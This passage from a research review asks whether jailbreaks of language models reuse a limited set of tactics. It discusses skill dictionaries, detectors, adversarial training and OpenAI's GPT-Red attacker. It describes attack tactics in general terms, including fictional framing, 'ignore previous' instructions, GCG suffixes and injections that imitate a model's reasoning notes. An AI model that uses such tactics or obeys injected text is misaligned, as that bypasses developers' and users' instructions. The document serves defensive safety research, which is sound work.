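An attack that needs both its meaning and its wording would be hard to tell apart from one that depends on the exact string, but testing many paraphrases of each prompt would help. If a tactic works in three of twenty wordings, its meaning probably contributes, but safety training may have covered the other seventeen. If it works only in the original wording, the particular tokens are the more likely cause.

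Ji et al. and Wei et al. each did part of this experiment, but on different prompts. Making both changes to the same prompts, with the same model and judge, would allow a direct comparison.

The test would have to account for how optimizers choose prompts. A search keeps the text that scores best, so even a small edit will usually lower the score, and this alone could make a readable optimized prompt look more dependent on its tokens than a handwritten one. Some of the original prompts will also have succeeded by luck, so researchers should rerun each one many times and use the new success rate as the baseline. They should also compare optimized and handwritten prompts with similar baseline rates.

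Unreadable suffixes are harder to fit into this design, because people can't agree on what a suffix means and so can't check whether a paraphrase preserves its meaning. Shuffling the tokens would at least show whether the suffix works only in a fixed order.

Changing a jailbreak's words or its meaning would not show whether the attack altered the model's judgement, so researchers should also record the model's internal harm and refusal signals for each version. If a paraphrase fails, these signals could show whether the model now detects harm it had missed, or had already detected the harm and has only started refusing again. The measurements take little compute because they need only the activations from reading the prompt, but they require access to the model's internals. For closed models, outside researchers could still change the words and the meaning, but they would have to infer the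 harm and refusal signals from the replies.

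## Does training on known tactics protect against new ones?

If attackers keep reusing a limited set of tactics, a model trained to resist those tactics should also withstand future jailbreaks. Researchers can test this by building a defence from older attacks and trying it on newer ones.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with a detector, a separate program that flags jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, and trained the detector on the first month's data. Nine months later, it still caught most jailbreaks, but its miss rate had risen from 0.2% to 5.5%.

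The researchers then let the detector label new prompts itself and retrained it on those labels every week. Over the whole period it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the fixed version, when both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector must label most new prompts correctly before it is retrained on them, so it fails on completely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which combines a suspicious prompt with known harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. It was better at catching attacks unlike the training data, such as GCG suffixes.

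### Breaking jailbreaks into skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "skills" from earlier ones. A skill is one describable move within a prompt, such as giving a request an academic pretext, and one jailbreak can use several.

An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the jailbreaks in 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many of these must have been near-duplicates, since each paper yielded about 530 on average. Sparse dictionary learning then reduced them to about 397 "primitives", and language models wrote a readable description of each.

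The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* lists this as a compression of about 35 times, but 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The figures might differ because the dictionary covers only attacks from before 15 August 2024, while the 16,901 may cover all 32 papers.

Sparse dictionary learning needs each skill as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}_i$. In its usual form, it looks for a set of primitives $D$ and weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ that minimize

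$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - D\mathbf{w}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error left after adding up the weighted primitives. The second is the total size of the weights. Penalizing this total pushes most weights to zero, so each skill is explained by a few primitives. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose that four numbers describe a skill and the dictionary has three primitives: a fictional setting $(1,0,0,0)$, a claim of expertise $(0,1,0,0)$ and a fixed output format $(0,0,1,0)$. A new attack presents its request as a lecture in a stage play, which gives $(0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2)$. The sum

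$$0.7 \times \text{fictional setting} + 0.6 \times \text{claim of expertise}$$

gives $(0.7, 0.6, 0, 0)$. The error is $0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$, about 6% of the attack's squared length of 0.90. Adding the output format would reduce the error only slightly, so a sparse reconstruction leaves it out. A second attack, $(0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.9)$, is mostly something the dictionary has no entry for. Its best reconstruction leaves 89% unexplained, and we would call it new.

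Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary from attacks published before the cutoff and used it to reconstruct skills from later ones. Reconstructing each later skill took about five to seven of the dictionary's primitives on average. Their explainability score rose as the dictionary took in more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. They interpret the levelling off as a sign that new attacks were adding fewer and fewer new skills.

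The rise is not surprising, since adding primitives can't make the best possible reconstruction worse. The plateau is more informative, but it could reflect the limits of the scoring. The later attacks come from only about three months of papers, and their inventors had presumably read the earlier ones. Many automated attackers are language models that may recall known jailbreaks, so the plateau could reflect attackers' familiarity with existing tactics more than the range of models' vulnerabilities.

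The five to seven primitives also seem like a lot, since one or two should be enough if a later skill only repeated an old one. Needing six could mean that the skill really combines old ones, or that the dictionary has no good match and approximates it from several poor ones.

### Would any attack look familiar?

Because language models describe the primitives in words, they may find familiar themes in anything. Almost every persuasive text sets a scene, claims some authority or asks for a format, and there are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives out of 397. Some combination will probably sound like a reasonable account of any prompt. The same concern applied to the themes in AutoDAN's prompts, but the researchers sorted those themselves.

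A similar problem has arisen in research on how language models work internally. Sparse autoencoders, close relatives of dictionary learning, split a model's activations into features, and another language model often writes a description of each feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. Good scores therefore don't guarantee that the method has found anything the model uses, and Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing against a random baseline.

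For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be a second dictionary of the same size made from harmless writing advice, such as tips for novelists and copywriters. If it explained the later attacks about as well as the first dictionary, the first one's high score would show only that jailbreaks are made of ordinary rhetoric.

Another check uses the model's activations instead of anyone's descriptions. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded Mistral-7B's activations on 1,494 jailbreak prompts, also from 32 papers. When they plotted the prompts in two dimensions, attack families with quite different wording overlapped substantially. This overlap supports the idea of shared skills.

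This support is modest, though. Kang and colleagues needed 25 dimensions to keep 73% of the variation between prompts, so families that overlap on a two-dimensional plot could be far apart in the other dimensions. The activations also come from the last token of each prompt, where the harmful request itself may account for much of the similarity.

By contrast, the probes of Kirch and colleagues transferred poorly to attack methods left out of training. They were often less accurate than random guessing on a new method, which means that some signs of success for the known methods were signs of failure for the new one. Both findings could be true if a model represents jailbreaks similarly overall but their success depends on smaller differences between them.

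### Training on combinations of skills

Training a model on the skills and testing it against later attacks avoids part of the problem with descriptions, because the model's refusals don't depend on how convincing the labels are. Dabas and colleagues' method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites a harmful request using several skills at once, such as a request for runnable code and a story that establishes authority, and trains the model on many such combinations.

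Combining primitives matters because even a short list produces more attacks than a developer can train on. With 397 primitives, there are about 79,000 pairs and more than 10 million sets of three, so the model has to generalize from a sample.

Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B gave fewer harmful replies to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with ASCoT than with the baseline defences. Dabas and colleagues report that the models still wrongly refused few harmless requests. They also compared an open model trained with ASCoT to two closed reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The open model resisted most attack families better than o4-mini and refused harmless requests about as often as the closed models.

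Dabas and colleagues also found that covering more skills in training improved robustness in a way that more data alone did not. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a model that had only learned to be more cautious would not need new skills to improve. Mismatched generalization would also lead us to expect broader coverage to help, since it adds situations that safety training had missed.

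Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50 to 100 jailbreaks, picked either at random or to spread as widely as possible across the model's activations, and counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 jailbreak queries. The wider selection produced more refusals in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 37. On WildJailbreak, one of the two sets, the model refused 461 queries after training on 100 random examples and 498 after training on 100 chosen ones. Going from 50 random examples to 100 had a far larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461. Doubling a random sample also widens its coverage, so these results don't contradict Dabas and colleagues, but they suggest that careful selection adds little to what a larger random sample provides.

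*AttentionSwitch* presents a more serious difficulty. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. Its inventors trained it on different kinds of harmful example to see how well it would generalize. The results, in percent, were:

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal rate |
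|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Training on harmful requests that used no tactics worked about as well as training on all three kinds. Training on handwritten jailbreaks alone worked slightly better than training on the full mixture that included them, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

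If a defence can reject 96% of attacks without training on any tactics, then resistance to unseen jailbreaks isn't evidence that those jailbreaks reuse old tactics. The model may only need to refuse more reliably when it recognizes harm. Zhao and colleagues' results make this plausible, since the models they studied usually still recognized a request as harmful when a GCG suffix stopped them from refusing it. Knowing the tactics should help most against persuasion, which often did change the models' judgement of harm. Reporting results for persuasive rewrites separately, with and without tactics in training, would test this.

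The over-refusal rates of 10% to 11% are also much higher than the share of ordinary harmless requests that the defence blocked, which was roughly 1.5% to 3%. Over-refusal tests typically use harmless requests that sound harmful, so a defence can have little effect on most users and still frustrate those with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

### An attacker that keeps learning

ASCoT trains against a fixed dictionary, while OpenAI has trained an attacker that changes as its targets improve. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks, which are always limited in size, and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

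Most of the work on GPT-Red concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes a model go against the instructions of its developer or user. The text may be in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. GPT-Red received less training on jailbreaks, so its results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

In each round of training, GPT-Red gets a goal and one place where it may insert text. It can try drafts on the target, called the defender, and read the responses before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task, so refusing everything earns it nothing. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

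Early in training, GPT-Red used one of the oldest human tactics, simple instructions to ignore what came before. It wrote more elaborate attacks later, as the defenders learned to resist the simple ones. Wallace and colleagues rejected any jailbreak that didn't resemble a plausible user conversation, so the jailbreaks had to be readable. Their printed example uses a fictional setting, as many handwritten prompts did in 2023. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, whose training data probably described such tactics.

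With a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Similarly, Self-RedTeam's comparison attacker used one tactic in 86% of its prompts when its defender never changed. Wallace and colleagues then trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed defenders, tested the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, and found that successful attacks did not always transfer.

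This is evidence against there being one tactic, or a fixed handful, that works on every model. There could still be only a few hundred skills in total, with different models weak to different ones. Some of the attacks may also have used the same tactic with wording tailored to one defender. Sorting the attacks by tactic before replaying them would help distinguish between these explanations.

### How far did the protection spread?

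OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It had already used earlier versions of the attacker on several previous models. The results depend a great deal on how different the test attacks were from those in training:

| Test attacks | Relation to training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | Failed on 0.05% |
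| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | Type that an early GPT-Red had found | Resisted 95.9% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in new settings | Held out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a public competition | Scenarios held out | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition | Held out | Resisted all |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post announcing the system, and the others come from Wallace and colleagues. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6.

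Protection therefore spread well beyond the exact attacks in training, but it was weaker against the held-out ones. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. The held-out attacks were therefore harder as well as new. Most of them also came from GPT-Red, which may use the same tactics in a new setting. The test measures resistance to stronger versions of familiar attacks more than resistance to unfamiliar tactics.

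GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human attacks, which are more independent but were also easier to resist. In OpenAI's comparison on GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-5.6's general abilities did not suffer and it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

### Was the new attack really new?

OpenAI says GPT-Red discovered a type of attack its researchers had not seen before. Reasoning models write notes to themselves as they work, and the attack plants text that looks like those notes, so the model treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. A team with no connection to OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had found a very similar attack around the same time, during a hacking contest OpenAI launched in August 2025, but OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack first.

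Two attackers independently finding the same tactic is good evidence that a given kind of model has weaknesses that searches tend to find. Recall is also a less likely explanation here than for the agreement between earlier automated attackers, because nobody seems to have published the tactic yet.

Whether the tactic is new depends on how specifically we describe it. Described broadly, the attacker impersonates a source that the model trusts, which people have done since the first jailbreaks claimed developer privileges. A dictionary of skills from 2024 could probably reconstruct that broad description quite well. Described more specifically, the attacker imitates the model's private reasoning, which would have made little sense against chatbots that had none.

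The general description wouldn't have helped a defender much. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. The test attacks were unusually strong because they came from a training run that specialized in them. Even so, an attack can fit a familiar description and still get past a model trained against similar attacks. A more convincing test of the skill dictionary would check whether the later attacks it reconstructs badly are also the ones that most often beat a model trained on the earlier skills.

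The set of tactics may also be limited only for a particular generation of models, because each new ability, such as reasoning, reading web pages or looking at images, gives attackers something else to imitate or exploit. GPT-Red is still weak at attacks that use images or build up over several turns, and people continue to find attacks that it misses. One of OpenAI's approaches is to give GPT-Red an attack a person devised and have it search for all the variations.
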